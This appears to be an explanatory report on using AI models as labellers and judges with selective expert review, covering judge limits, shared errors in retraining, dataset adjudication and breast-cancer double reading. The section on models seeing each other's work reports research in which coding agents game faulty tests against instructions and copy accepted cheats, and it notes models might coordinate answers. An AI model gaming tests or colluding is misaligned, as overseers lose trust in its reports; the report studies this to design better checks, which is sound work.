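Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is right no more often than the model it evaluates, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at most double the value of each expert label. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong, and a judge also makes 50 mistakes in marking the answers. At best, the judge flags all 50 wrong answers and 50 right ones. Half of its flags are then false alarms, and each expert label is worth 1.9 labels used without the judge. If the judge missed all 50 wrong answers, it would mark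 every answer right and be useless, although it would still agree with the expert 95% of the time.

A real judge could fall well below the limit. If the hospital used the weaker model to judge the stronger one, marking an answer wrong whenever the two disagreed, 300 expert labels would be worth only about 330. If the models' errors were independent, the same labels would be worth about 400.

Tests of real models gave similar results. On a large multiple-choice exam and a chatbot benchmark, Dorner and colleagues found gains of more than a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama-2-7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict helped somewhat, but the gain stayed below a factor of two when the judge was the weaker model. The models they tested are old, but the proof applies regardless of the model.

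Using a judge without expert correction can produce a wrong ranking when the models are better than the judge. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right wherever the judge is right and on some additional questions. Dorner and colleagues showed that the judge then ranks the models in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy, because it marks each of those additional correct answers as wrong.

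The limit is looser when checking an answer is easier than producing it. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates could make each expert label worth up to four labels, and one that makes a tenth as many could make it worth up to 20. Such judges are possible in software with good tests, but less likely where the judge has to solve the problem itself to know whether an answer is right.

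The limit also assumes that the expert's labels come from a simple random sample. The hospital can do better because its pharmacist reviews every dispute, so only the agreed cases contribute uncertainty. Auditing 300 of them measures the stronger model's error rate as precisely as reviewing about 660 prescriptions drawn at random from the full set. This doesn't contradict the limit, because the pharmacist has also reviewed 10,080 disputes.

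Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, use a formula that combines a judge with unequal sampling. Each case starts with the judge's score, m. If an expert reviewed the case and gave it the score e, the estimate for that case becomes

m + (e − m)/π,

where π is the chance that the operator selected it for review. The weighted audit described above is a special case. If m is 0 for "no error" on every agreed case, an error found by the expert counts as 1/π errors, which is 10 for a high-risk prescription and 200 for any other.

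Wang and Li also tested whether m should be the judge's probability or only its verdict. They used three language models to label texts for social science, for example to compare how often partisan and centrist news outlets publish opinion. With this correction, probabilities reduced the error of the final estimates by 3.4% to 20.8% compared with verdicts alone. Achieving the same reduction with verdicts would take roughly 7% to 60% more expert labels, while using probabilities requires almost nothing extra from the operator.

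Some newer methods aim to reduce the number of expert labels further by making more assumptions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's rates of correct and false acceptance into the estimate and allows them to differ between groups of cases. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2026) combines many automated ratings with a few human ones by assuming that a small number of underlying skills explains how every model performs on every prompt. With as little as 10% of the human labels, its method recovered the ranking of models within categories of prompts. An operator could use such a method to choose between models, but should check its predictions on randomly audited cases left out of the fitting. If the assumption fails on cases that mislead every automated rater, only expert labels can reveal the failure.

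## Training models on the results of the review

In the hospital examples so far, the pharmacist's verdicts corrected answers or measured accuracy, and the models stayed the same. A developer can also train the models on the results, but then has to decide what to do with the cases where the models agreed. If the developer treats those answers as correct, the models learn from their shared errors.

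### One round of retraining

The hospital's 100,000 prescriptions yield 10,080 labels from the pharmacist, who still makes no mistakes, and 89,920 labels on which the two models agreed. About 2,460 of the labels are wrong, all of them answers that both models already gave. The developer retrains both models on all 100,000 labels, then runs the models on the next 100,000 prescriptions.

Suppose the number of disputes halves. Two very different outcomes fit that result:

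| Prescriptions | Before training | After, with fewer errors | After, with more similar errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the weaker model wrong | 7,540 | 3,770 | 3,770 |
| Only the stronger model wrong | 2,540 | 1,270 | 1,270 |
| Disputes | 10,080 | 5,040 | 5,040 |
| Both wrong | 2,460 | 1,230 | 3,730 |
| Stronger model's errors in total | 5,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |

In the last column, the stronger model is no more accurate than before. Half of the errors that used to cause disputes are now shared, and the error correlation rose from 0.3 to 0.58. The pharmacist does half as much work and reaches the same verdicts as in the middle column, but the residual risk rose by half. An audit of 300 agreed cases would find about 4 errors in the middle column and 12 in the last.

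The result in the last column is a real possibility because a label from a shared error rewards both models for the mistake, and they may extend it to similar prescriptions. A pharmacist's label, by contrast, always contradicts at least one model.

### How accepted errors grow

Most of the evidence comes from *majority-vote training*, which has one model answer each question many times and rewards the most common answer. This is a harsher test than training on agreement between different models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measured an error correlation of 0.68 between answers from the same model and 0.47 between models from different families. It also found that training on agreement among different models recovered most of the gain from training on true labels.

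*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) works out how majority-vote training changes a model's answers to a single question. A full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a fixed factor, which depends on how strongly the training penalises changes to the model. If the factor is 2.7, an answer that the model gives 60% of the time rises to 80% after one update, 92% after two and 97% after three. Each step of real training makes only part of this change, but it favours the majority answer whether that answer is right or wrong.

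More votes don't help if the majority is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the error due to chance, which shrinks with more votes, from the error of a model that favours the wrong answer. If a model is right 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a label based on one answer is wrong 60% of the time, and one based on the majority of 101 answers is wrong about 98% of the time.

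He, Zuo and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems in this way. At first it did as well as a copy trained on true labels. Then its answers kept getting more consistent while the accuracy of its labels and its scores on separate tests fell. The most stable settings they found only delayed the collapse until around 1,000 training steps.

The closest experiment to the hospital's cycle mixes the two kinds of label. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, bought true labels for 20% of the training problems and used majority answers for the rest. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests for models of three sizes, in billions of parameters:

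| Training labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answers only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| True labels for a random 20%, majority answers for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| True labels for the 20% chosen by how divided the answers were, majority answers for the rest | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| True labels for a chosen 20%, doubtful majority answers dropped | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
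| True labels for all | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

The method in the third row most resembles disagreement-based review, and its true labels made almost no difference. The method in the fourth row uses small classifiers to predict which majority answers are reliable. It keeps those answers, gets true labels for the problems where a wrong answer would mislead training most, and discards the rest. Training on the 20% alone, without majority answers, beat adding majority answers for everything else.

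The hospital's agreed answers are probably much more accurate than these majority answers, since only 2.7% of them are wrong. But the experiment suggests that an answer can be reliable enough to use and still not be worth training on. The operator can send out all the agreed answers but train on only some of them.

Agreement and accuracy can also rise together. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025) had three copies of a small model discuss each question, then trained the model to prefer the reasoning behind the majority answer. For one 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy after discussion rose from 32.8% to 59.7% on a set of mathematics problems. None of these experiments repeated the full cycle with two different models and an expert, so we don't know how fast shared errors would build up in a real committee.

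### Why some wrong labels do little damage

A training step combines the effects of many questions, so wrong labels matter most when they push the model in the same direction. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) measured this in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* by comparing each update with the one that true labels would have produced. A score of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative score means they at least partly oppose each other.

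When the researchers made 20% of the rewards wrong at random, the score stayed at about 1. When they made 20% wrong using a rule based on response length, the score fell to 0.29, and at 31% it was −0.13. Errors in majority-vote labels had effects like those of the random errors. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the model's majority answer was right on 13 of 66 hard test problems where it had previously been wrong, because the model had learned from other problems.

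This is good evidence that a few thousand scattered mistakes wouldn't ruin the hospital's training. It is weaker evidence that the mistakes a committee accepts would be harmless. Two different models are unlikely to make the same random slip, so their shared errors probably include more that follow a pattern, such as a debunked claim about one class of drugs. Wilson and colleagues expect the method to fail on widespread misconceptions. Their runs were also short, and the model trained on true labels still did better. Its majority answers were right on 84.5% of test problems, compared with 77.2%.

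*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces the later collapse to a similar cause, a direction of change that many training problems share. Removing that direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

### The part of an error that judges share

Many training methods have judges score a model's answers and then reward the answers with the highest average score. Suppose three judges give scores of 9, 8 and 7 to an explanation that deserves 6 out of 10. They share an error of +2, perhaps because the explanation's confident tone raises all their scores, and their individual errors are +1, 0 and −1. Without the individual errors, all three judges would agree on a score of 8, which is still 2 points too high.

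Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's error in this way, into a common part c and an individual part u. In the simplest version, all the parts average zero and are independent of each other, and the individual parts are equally variable. For J judges,

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J,

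where disagreement is the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean. The common part doesn't appear in the second formula. As with the consistent shared errors described earlier, no analysis of the scores alone can recover it without further assumptions.

A model that searches for high scores will tend to find answers that the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab calculate that when a system generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score, that score is expected to exceed the answer's true quality by at most √(2v · ln K), where v is the variance of the average score's error. Suppose the common and individual parts of a judge's error each have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the system picks from 32 answers. The limit is 3.7 points with one judge and 2.9 with four, and it stays above 2.6 however many judges the operator adds. The limit is more than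 twice as high with 32 answers as with 2.

This result assumes that the judges' scores are on a common scale and that very large errors are rare, roughly as in a normal distribution. It covers only a single search against fixed judges. Repeated training can push a model towards answers the judges have never been tested on, and Afrin and Shihab don't extend their guarantee to that case.

To measure the common part, the operator needs an *anchor*, a measure of quality from outside the group of judges. One imperfect anchor isn't enough, because its mistakes look like an error that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab therefore require two anchors whose errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. They recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact answer checker and a separate judge.

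That condition is hard to meet. When they compared two judge models from different families as possible anchors, the correlation between the judges' scores was 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended questions. Their formal guarantee was also too loose to be useful with 80 pairs of answers, and they estimate that it would need about 100,000. A hospital that only wants to know how often its models share an error can instead audit cases where the models agree.

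Afrin and Shihab also tested whether disputed cases make better training data than random ones. In three pairs of training runs, training on questions that judges disagreed about raised a separate judge's score by 0.023 on average (95% interval −0.023 to 0.069). This is too little data to tell whether disputed cases are better.

### When models see each other's work

Models can also lose their independence without retraining if one reads another's answers before giving its own. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this with programming problems in which one test was faulty, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An honest agent could either submit a correct program that failed the faulty test or report the problem.

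Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier code. Among those who saw a cheat that the system had marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

These figures give a rough idea of the damage to a committee of two. If each agent cheats on 7% of tasks independently, both cheat on the same task about 0.5% of the time. If the second agent sees the first one's accepted work and copies 94% of the cheats, that rises to about 6.6%, and comparing their answers would expose hardly any of the first agent's cheating.

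Cheats influenced other agents even after being caught. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. A warning from an honest agent cut cheating to 20% if the cheat hadn't been marked as accepted in the record, but only to 82% if it had. So an operator that posts agreed answers to a shared log as "accepted" before anyone checks them could make a shared error more common and harder to reverse.

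Vaid studied deliberate rule-breaking on one kind of task, and honest mistakes may spread less easily. Models also differed a lot, with Claude Opus 5.5 reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Models might coordinate their answers, in which case their agreement would not be evidence that they were right.

### Keeping some checks out of the cycle

**Labels from random agreed cases.** Auditing 300 of the hospital's agreed prescriptions corrects only about 8 of its 2,460 wrong labels, so the corrections hardly improve the training data. The audit is more useful for finding patterns in the errors. If five of the eight errors involve the same drug, the developer can leave all agreed answers about that drug out of training until a pharmacist has checked them. Audited cases can also train a filter like the one Wang, Lu and colleagues used to drop doubtful answers.

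A committee member that never trains on the committee's labels can't learn new errors from them, so it may still disagree when the retrained models converge on a mistake. It won't expose errors it already shared with them. It should also differ from the trained models, because Goel and colleagues found that judge models gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after accounting for accuracy. The evidence for keeping a member out of training is indirect. That member is better used for checking than for labelling, since Wilson and colleagues found that labels from a frozen early version of a model were much less useful for training than labels from its current version.

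Each model should answer in a fresh session, without access to the other models' answers or to a shared record. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of the agents exposed to an accepted cheat on one problem also broke the rule on the next problem in the same conversation. The rate fell to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, close to the 32% among agents who had seen no cheat. Separate sessions prevent models from copying each other's answers, but they don't remove errors the models learned from the same training data.

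**A fixed test set scored by experts can show whether training makes a model worse.** He, Zuo and colleagues could see their model getting worse only because they had true answers to compare it with. The hospital could have pharmacists check 1,000 randomly chosen prescriptions, including ones on which the models agree, and never use them for training. At six minutes each, the checks would take 100 hours, and the hospital could then score every new version of its models without more expert time. In the retraining example, the test set would contain about 25 shared errors before training and either 12 or 37 afterwards, depending on the outcome. If the number rose, the developer could stop training or return to an earlier version. The hospital would still need fresh audits, because a fixed set contains no prescriptions for drugs introduced later.

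## Adjudication of disagreements in dataset labelling

People who build datasets have long used disagreement to ration an expert's time. In the standard procedure, two annotators label every item separately. The project accepts matching labels, and a more senior annotator, the adjudicator, settles the rest. This is the hospital's procedure with people in place of the models.

*Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), a study of multi-step reasoning by language models, is a typical example of adjudication. Two annotators judged each of 2,598 responses. An adjudicator decided 823 of them (31.7%), and the other 1,775 were merged without further review. The adjudication rate is high partly because a single disputed step sent the whole response to the adjudicator. The annotators disagreed about the soundness of some step in 22.9% of responses, but about the correctness of the answer in only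 0.3%.

Some projects have procedures that can catch errors annotators share. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, a surgical resident checked the whole merged file, including the entries on which two students had agreed. In *Universal Dependencies for Learner English* (2016), a collection of sentences with grammatical labels, a second annotator reviewed the first one's work. Reviewers approved each word's label by deleting a marker beside it, so they couldn't approve a label by skipping it. The adjudicator could choose a third label or correct mistakes that both annotators had missed.

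### Disagreement rates and costs

Disagreement rates vary widely. In *Using Large Language Models to Automate Data Extraction From Surgical Pathology Reports*, two reviewers differed on only 9 of 1,008 answers. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, found that Reddit moderators disputed one case in seven. In the tutoring project that He and colleagues studied, the two experts at first disagreed on 336 of 825 utterances, or 41%.

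When disputes are rare, the two first readings take most of the experts' time. The two pathology reviewers spent 286 minutes on theirs, and settling nine differences would add little to that. Disputes are more common when researchers screen papers for a review, and *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* reports that using one reader instead of two saves about 60% of their time. Double screening therefore takes about 2.5 times as long as single screening, so as a rough estimate, settling conflicts and coordinating the readers may take about half as long as one full reading. If models do the first readings, nearly all of the experts' time goes to adjudication.

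### Errors among matching labels

Counting only mismatches can lead a project's staff to believe that no errors remain. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* describes a medical project in which two people typed in every record. After supervisors corrected the mismatches, the project reported a final error rate of 0%.

Other evidence suggests that double entry misses some errors. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* combined many studies and found an average error rate of 0.29% after single entry and 0.14% after double entry. If two typists made independent mistakes, both would get the same field wrong only about once in 120,000 fields, but the measured rate after double entry is about one in 700. If both typists made all the remaining errors, the correlation between their errors would be about 0.48, within the range for language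 models. This comparison is rough because the two averages come from different studies.

Reviewers' errors seem much closer to independent in paper screening. In a trial cited by *Characteristics and recovery methods*, single reviewers missed 13% of relevant studies and pairs of reviewers missed about 3%, not far above the 1.8% expected if their errors were independent.

Very few relabelling studies seem to report all three of the disagreement rate, the cost of adjudication and the error rate among matching labels. Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020), in *TACRED Revisited*, measured two of these, the disagreement rate and the error rate among matching labels. Crowd workers had labelled each sentence in their dataset with the relation between two names, such as employer and employee. They ran 49 models on the test set. Trained annotators then relabelled all 1,923 examples on which at least half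 of the models contradicted the crowd's label, and changed 49.9% of them. The annotators also relabelled 427 examples on which at least 39 models matched the label, and changed 8.9%.

The 8.9% comes from a sample with few "no relation" labels, so it isn't the error rate for all agreed cases. Alt and colleagues drew up to 20 examples of each relation, so 407 of the 427 examples had a label that named a relation, whereas about four-fifths of the dataset is labelled "no relation". All 38 corrections were among the 407. The 20 "no relation" examples had no errors, but a sample that small is compatible with anything from zero to about 1,600 wrong "no relation" labels among the test examples that disagreement didn't flag.

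The dataset's creators had earlier checked 300 randomly chosen labels and found 6.7% wrong, which would mean about 1,030 wrong labels in the test set. The annotators corrected 960 labels in the disputed group, so most of the errors may have been in that group. But the sample is too small to rule out a total of 1,500 wrong labels.

After the relabelling, the models' average score rose from 62.1 to 70.1. Part of that rise may come from the bias that the FDA describes in medical testing, because wrong labels that matched most models' answers usually went uncorrected and still counted in the models' favour.

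### A program as the second reader

ETS, which runs the GRE admissions test for graduate schools, had more than 1.3 million essays to grade in 2012, according to its own figures. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, describe how it used a scoring program, e-rater, to reduce the number of human readings:

1. One person and e-rater each score the essay.
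2. If the scores are close enough, the person's score stands.
3. If not, a second person reads the essay, and the final score is the average of the two human scores.
4. If the two people differ by more than a point, another person reads it.

ETS set the threshold in step 2 at half a point on a 1-to-6 scale, based on research by Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues in *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts* (2012). Assuming a fifth of essays crossed that threshold, 1.3 million essays would need about 1.56 million human readings, instead of 2.6 million if every essay were read twice.

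Since e-rater's score never counts towards the result, an inaccurate program mostly wastes human readers' time. In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014) simulated training e-rater on essays by weaker test takers. The need for adjudication rose by 5% to 8%, but the final scores moved closer to those from all-human scoring, probably because more essays got a second human reader.

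The procedure fails when the person and the program make the same mistake. Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani found that on one type of GRE essay, scores from a version of e-rater that ignored content correlated at 0.79 with a human reader's scores, compared with 0.74 between two human readers (*Performance of a Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring*, 2014). They concluded that content had little influence on the human scores either. A fluent essay with little content could therefore get a high score from both the person and the program, and no second person would read it.

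Deliberate tricks are easier to catch. In *Stumping e-rater*, writing experts produced 30 essays meant to earn too high a score from the scoring program, and 26 did, some by repeating the same paragraphs. The human readers gave those essays lower scores, so a large enough gap would have triggered a review by a second reader.

### Three ways to use an expert's time

For each of the 6,595 tutoring utterances that their six models labelled, He and colleagues measured disagreement by *vote entropy*:

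D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ 6,

where p is the share of the six votes that a label received, and the sum runs over all labels with at least one vote. D is 0 if all the models agree, 0.25 if one dissents, 0.39 if they split evenly between two labels, and 1 if they choose six different labels.

They then tested three ways for the two experts to help a language model revise the project's early codebook. In *codebook verifying*, the experts edited changes that the model had drafted from disputed cases. In *question answering*, each expert answered 36 questions that the model had written about recurring ambiguities. *Rationale labelling* is the method described at the start, in which the experts labelled 120 disputed utterances and gave reasons. The table shows how often the six models' combined labels matched the experts' on 4,032 other utterances:

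| Codebook | Hours per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | – | 53.4% |
| Revised by a language model alone | 0 | 53.1% |
| Codebook verifying | 0.9 | 52.0% to 53.7% |
| Question answering | 3.0 | 55.2% to 60.5% |
| Rationale labelling | 2.8 | 64.9% |
| Revised by the experts over six months | About 300 | 57.8% |

Editing the model's drafts was almost useless, perhaps because the model had to guess which side of each boundary the experts would choose. Labels with reasons gave the model this information directly.

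The experts' 300 hours cover the whole project, including thousands of labels, so the method did not cut the work a hundredfold. The experts also did the rationale labelling last, after about four hours on the other two methods, and one wrote that their understanding of the codes had grown as they worked.

No condition gave the experts randomly chosen utterances, so the study does not isolate the benefit of selecting by disagreement. The experts' reasons for labelling 120 random utterances might have helped just as much. The program that chose the utterances also selected for variety. For each of 12 labels, it picked ten utterances that at least one model had given that label, preferring those that added new competing labels, and used entropy only to break ties.

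A random sample would probably miss rare labels. For example, only 12 of the 6,595 utterances got any vote for praising a student's traits. A project could avoid this by sampling a few utterances per label without favouring disputed ones. At this study's pace, the experts would have needed less than six hours in total to label 120 such utterances.

### Turning a ruling into a rule

An expert's ruling on a disputed case normally corrects only that case. If the expert also gives a reason, a person or model can turn it into a written rule that settles later cases of the same kind. The 120 rulings raised accuracy by 11.5 percentage points over the early codebook. On 6,595 utterances, that gain would be about 760 more correct labels, or six per ruling. On a million similar utterances, it would be 115,000, or nearly 1,000 per ruling, for the same few hours of expert work.

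Turning an expert's ruling into a rule for similar cases may save more expert time than selective review itself, but it also spreads any mistake beyond the original case. If the ruling is wrong, all the models may apply it to every similar case and agree with each other, so a review of disagreements would miss the errors. An audit of agreed cases should therefore include some decided by each new rule.

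Written guidelines can also be incomplete. The annotators in *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) revised their guidelines after several rounds of discussion to settle disputes. But a new annotator labelled 66.7% of items as stigmatising, compared with 30.0% and 24.7% for two returning annotators. The returning annotators may have learned things from the discussions that they never added to the guidelines.

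### When neither annotator is wrong

The main objection to adjudication is that some disputes have no single right answer. If 55 of 100 people find a comment offensive and 45 don't, a verdict of "offensive" gives it the same label as a comment that offends everyone, and a model trained on these labels can't learn the difference.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that 13 language models disagreed much more about texts that divided human coders. It attributed much of this disagreement to ambiguity in the text or the codebook, although difficult texts with a clear right answer could produce the same pattern. Alipour and colleagues found that disputes on Reddit often involved behaviour such as trolling, where moderators have to guess what the user intended.

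One reply is to ask a question that has an answer, such as what percentage of a group would find a comment toxic. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) put this question to language models and people, and checked their estimates against at least 50 direct ratings per comment from members of the group. For women's judgements, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. Amin and colleagues expect models to do worse on small or very specific groups, and they still want people to make the judgements when a decision's legitimacy depends on their taking part.

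A dataset can keep more than one label for an item even when its use requires a single decision, such as whether a moderator should leave a post up or remove it. In the learner-English project, adjudicators recorded acceptable alternatives alongside the label they chose.

### Sorting disputes

Many disagreements between raters are inconsequential. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two raters answered 500 questions about cancer patients' records, and an adjudicator settled 143 of them. In 39% of those, the raters' answers were equivalent, and in another 36% the difference had no clinical importance. Clinically significant disagreements made up 8% (12 cases), and 7% came from an ambiguous question or ambiguous evidence.

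In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a study of AI agents that write software, adjudicating 110 differing entries changed only 17 of the original labels. Many of the disputes were about whether to write "not observed" or "unknown", and a sentence in the instructions might have prevented them.

A project can sort its disputes by asking both annotators to look again, without seeing each other's labels, and to name the rule they applied:

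| Kind of dispute | Typical sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Error | One annotator notices a mistake and changes the label | Correct the label |
| Unclear instruction | The annotators apply different rules, or find none that fits | Write a rule and recheck similar items |
| Real difference | They accept the same facts and the same rule but still differ | Keep both labels, and let someone with authority make any decision |

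If annotators' scores converge when they rescore texts, that alone doesn't prove that the first scores were wrong. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts, and their scores changed most where they had disagreed most. They may have been correcting mistakes, but scores that were extreme partly by chance also tend to move back towards the average on a second scoring.

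Asking which rule was applied also works with models. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave two models the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. When they disagreed about whether a post was rude, the first model cited the definition of rudeness more often, and the second cited the exceptions more often. Across all types of disagreement, people preferred the first model's use of the policy 51% of the time, so choosing one model over the other would have settled little. The policy needs to specify when the exceptions apply.

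Some disputes disappear when annotators answer narrower questions. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, Reynolds (2026) records separately whether a model completed its task, followed the policy and created a visible safety risk. Two people who disagree on a single pass-or-fail label might agree on all three. The scheme also lets annotators leave an item unresolved. Reynolds has tried the scheme on only 18 items.

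### Measuring harmful content at Pinterest

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses model labels to estimate each day what share of views on the image-sharing site Pinterest goes to content that breaks a given policy. The team tested a panel of three models that decides by majority vote, so disagreements never reach an expert. On a score that combines missed violations and false alarms, the panel came within 1.8 points of a single human reviewer on one policy and 0.6 on another. A majority vote of three human reviewers beat the single reviewer by 3.4 and 2.7 points.

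Pinterest has people check a random subsample of the model labels it uses every day, not just disputed cases. This matters because violations are rare. If 0.1% of views go to violating content, and a labeller catches 90% of it but wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else, the measured rate will be 0.19%, almost double the true rate.

Experts also study flagged posts that have many views and keep appearing in the daily samples. They decide whether each one reveals an ambiguity in the policy, a new threat or a false detection. An ambiguity leads to a clearer policy and prompt, a new threat goes to the enforcement teams, and a false detection becomes a test case. Dobi and colleagues found that inconsistent decisions on ambiguous cases and changes in the mix of topics often move the daily figures more than sampling error does. Labelling more posts doesn't help much with inconsistent decisions, so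 the team improves the prompt and has people check selected cases.

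## Breast cancer screening: two readers and an arbitrator

Many breast cancer screening programmes work like a labelling project with two annotators and an adjudicator. They are especially useful as evidence about the method because they can count some of the readers' shared errors without random audits. If both readers miss a cancer, it is often diagnosed within a few years.

### How double reading works

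A screening programme invites women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. In *double reading*, two specialists each decide whether the images are suspicious enough to *recall* the woman for further tests. If they disagree, the case goes to what British programmes call arbitration and Norwegian ones call consensus. Some centres arbitrate only disagreements, while others also arbitrate cases that both readers want to recall. Under either rule, nobody reviews the images again when both readers see nothing suspicious.

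Two kinds of later diagnosis can reveal a mistake. An *interval cancer* is diagnosed between screenings, often because the woman has noticed a symptom. A *next-round cancer* is found at the next screening, two years later in Norway and three in Britain. Researchers summarise a programme's accuracy by its sensitivity, the share of cancers it recalls, and its specificity, the share of women without cancer it does not recall.

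### Cancers after two normal readings

Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women screened by BreastScreen Norway, the national programme, between 2006 and 2017. Two radiologists independently scored each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious). If either scored a breast 2 or higher, the case went to a consensus discussion, and a third radiologist joined if the first two could not agree.

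| Result of the screening | Women | Interval cancers | Interval cancers per 1,000 women | Next-round cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both radiologists scored it normal | 437,096 | 735 | 1.7 | 1,650 |
| Dismissed at consensus | 30,242 | 117 | 3.9 | 277 |
| Recalled, no cancer found | 16,756 | 59 | 3.5 | 89 |
| Recalled, cancer found | 3,024 | – | – | – |

Of the 3,024 cancers found at screening, one of the two radiologists had scored 697, or 23%, as normal. A programme with only one of the two readers, picked at random, would have missed about half of those, or nearly 350. To find the 697, the radiologists had to discuss 35,818 disagreements, about 51 for each cancer.

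The rates in the table suggest that disagreement is a useful warning even when the consensus meeting decides against a recall. Women dismissed at consensus were more than twice as likely to have an interval cancer as women with two normal readings. Martiniussen and colleagues therefore suggest inviting dismissed women back after one year instead of two.

But there were 14 times as many women with two normal readings, and they had 81% of the interval cancers and 82% of the next-round cancers. An extra screening of the dismissed women could have caught at most 394 of the 2,927 later cancers.

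Readers could not have caught all of these cancers, because some tumours are invisible at screening or grow afterwards. Researchers estimate the share that were reading errors by reviewing the original screening images. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* classed 8 of 46 interval cancers (17%) as clear misses and 19 (41%) as true negatives, with the rest in between. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) found visible signs in 37 of 119 interval cancers (31%) from a Swiss programme.

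If 17% to 31% of the 735 Norwegian interval cancers that followed two normal readings were visible at screening, both radiologists missed about 130 to 230 visible cancers. Both radiologists flagged 2,327 of the cancers found at screening and only one flagged 697, so by the capture-recapture formula, independent readers would have jointly missed at most about 52. The comparison is rough because the percentages come from other programmes, and reviewers who know that a woman has cancer see more than an ordinary reader would. Still, the higher estimate leaves out visible cancers that were not found until the next screening round, so the two readers probably tended to miss the same cancers.

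The cancers caught through disagreement were also less advanced than the others. The invasive tumours among them had a median diameter of 11 mm, and 16% had spread to the lymph nodes, compared with 14 mm and 24% for those that both radiologists flagged, and 19 mm and 40% for interval cancers after two normal readings. This doesn't prove that readers share their worst errors, because the interval cancers had up to two more years to grow. But a programme that measured the benefit of disagreement only by the number of cancers caught would overstate how much danger it had removed.

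### Replacing the second reader with AI

Britain has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, so giving one of the two readings to an AI system is an obvious way to save time. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using old mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres. Google's AI system could not process about 9% of the cases, for example because the woman had implants. After a few more exclusions, 45,602 women remained.

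The study compared two ways of screening the same women. The human arm used the recall decisions of the two people who had originally read the images, and the AI arm replaced the second person's decisions with the AI's. Warren and colleagues had 22 experienced readers, working in pairs, arbitrate 8,732 cases, whereas earlier studies had simulated the arbitrators' decisions. The pairs looked at the current mammograms and any from the previous round, then at the earlier readers' opinions. In the AI arm, they also saw boxes that the AI had drawn around suspicious areas. Follow-up over 39 months showed which women had cancer.

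| Work for people | Human arm | AI arm | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen readings, including women the AI could not process | 99,912 | 54,310 | −46% |
| Arbitrations at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements | 891 | 2,158 | +142% |
| Arbitrations at the centre that arbitrates every proposed recall | 2,558 | 3,125 | +22% |

The increase was smaller at the second centre partly because it already arbitrated cases that both readers wanted to recall. Its human readers also flagged more women to begin with.

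Warren and colleagues estimate that using the AI would reduce total reading time by 40%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. On the same assumption, however, the counts in the table give a saving of only about 31%. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) attributes the factor of five to a 2005 study that timed arbitrations at 132 seconds and single readings at 25. If an arbitration took ten times as long as a reading, the saving would be 20%, and at about 25 times as long there would be no saving. It therefore seems safe to assume some saving, though its size is uncertain.

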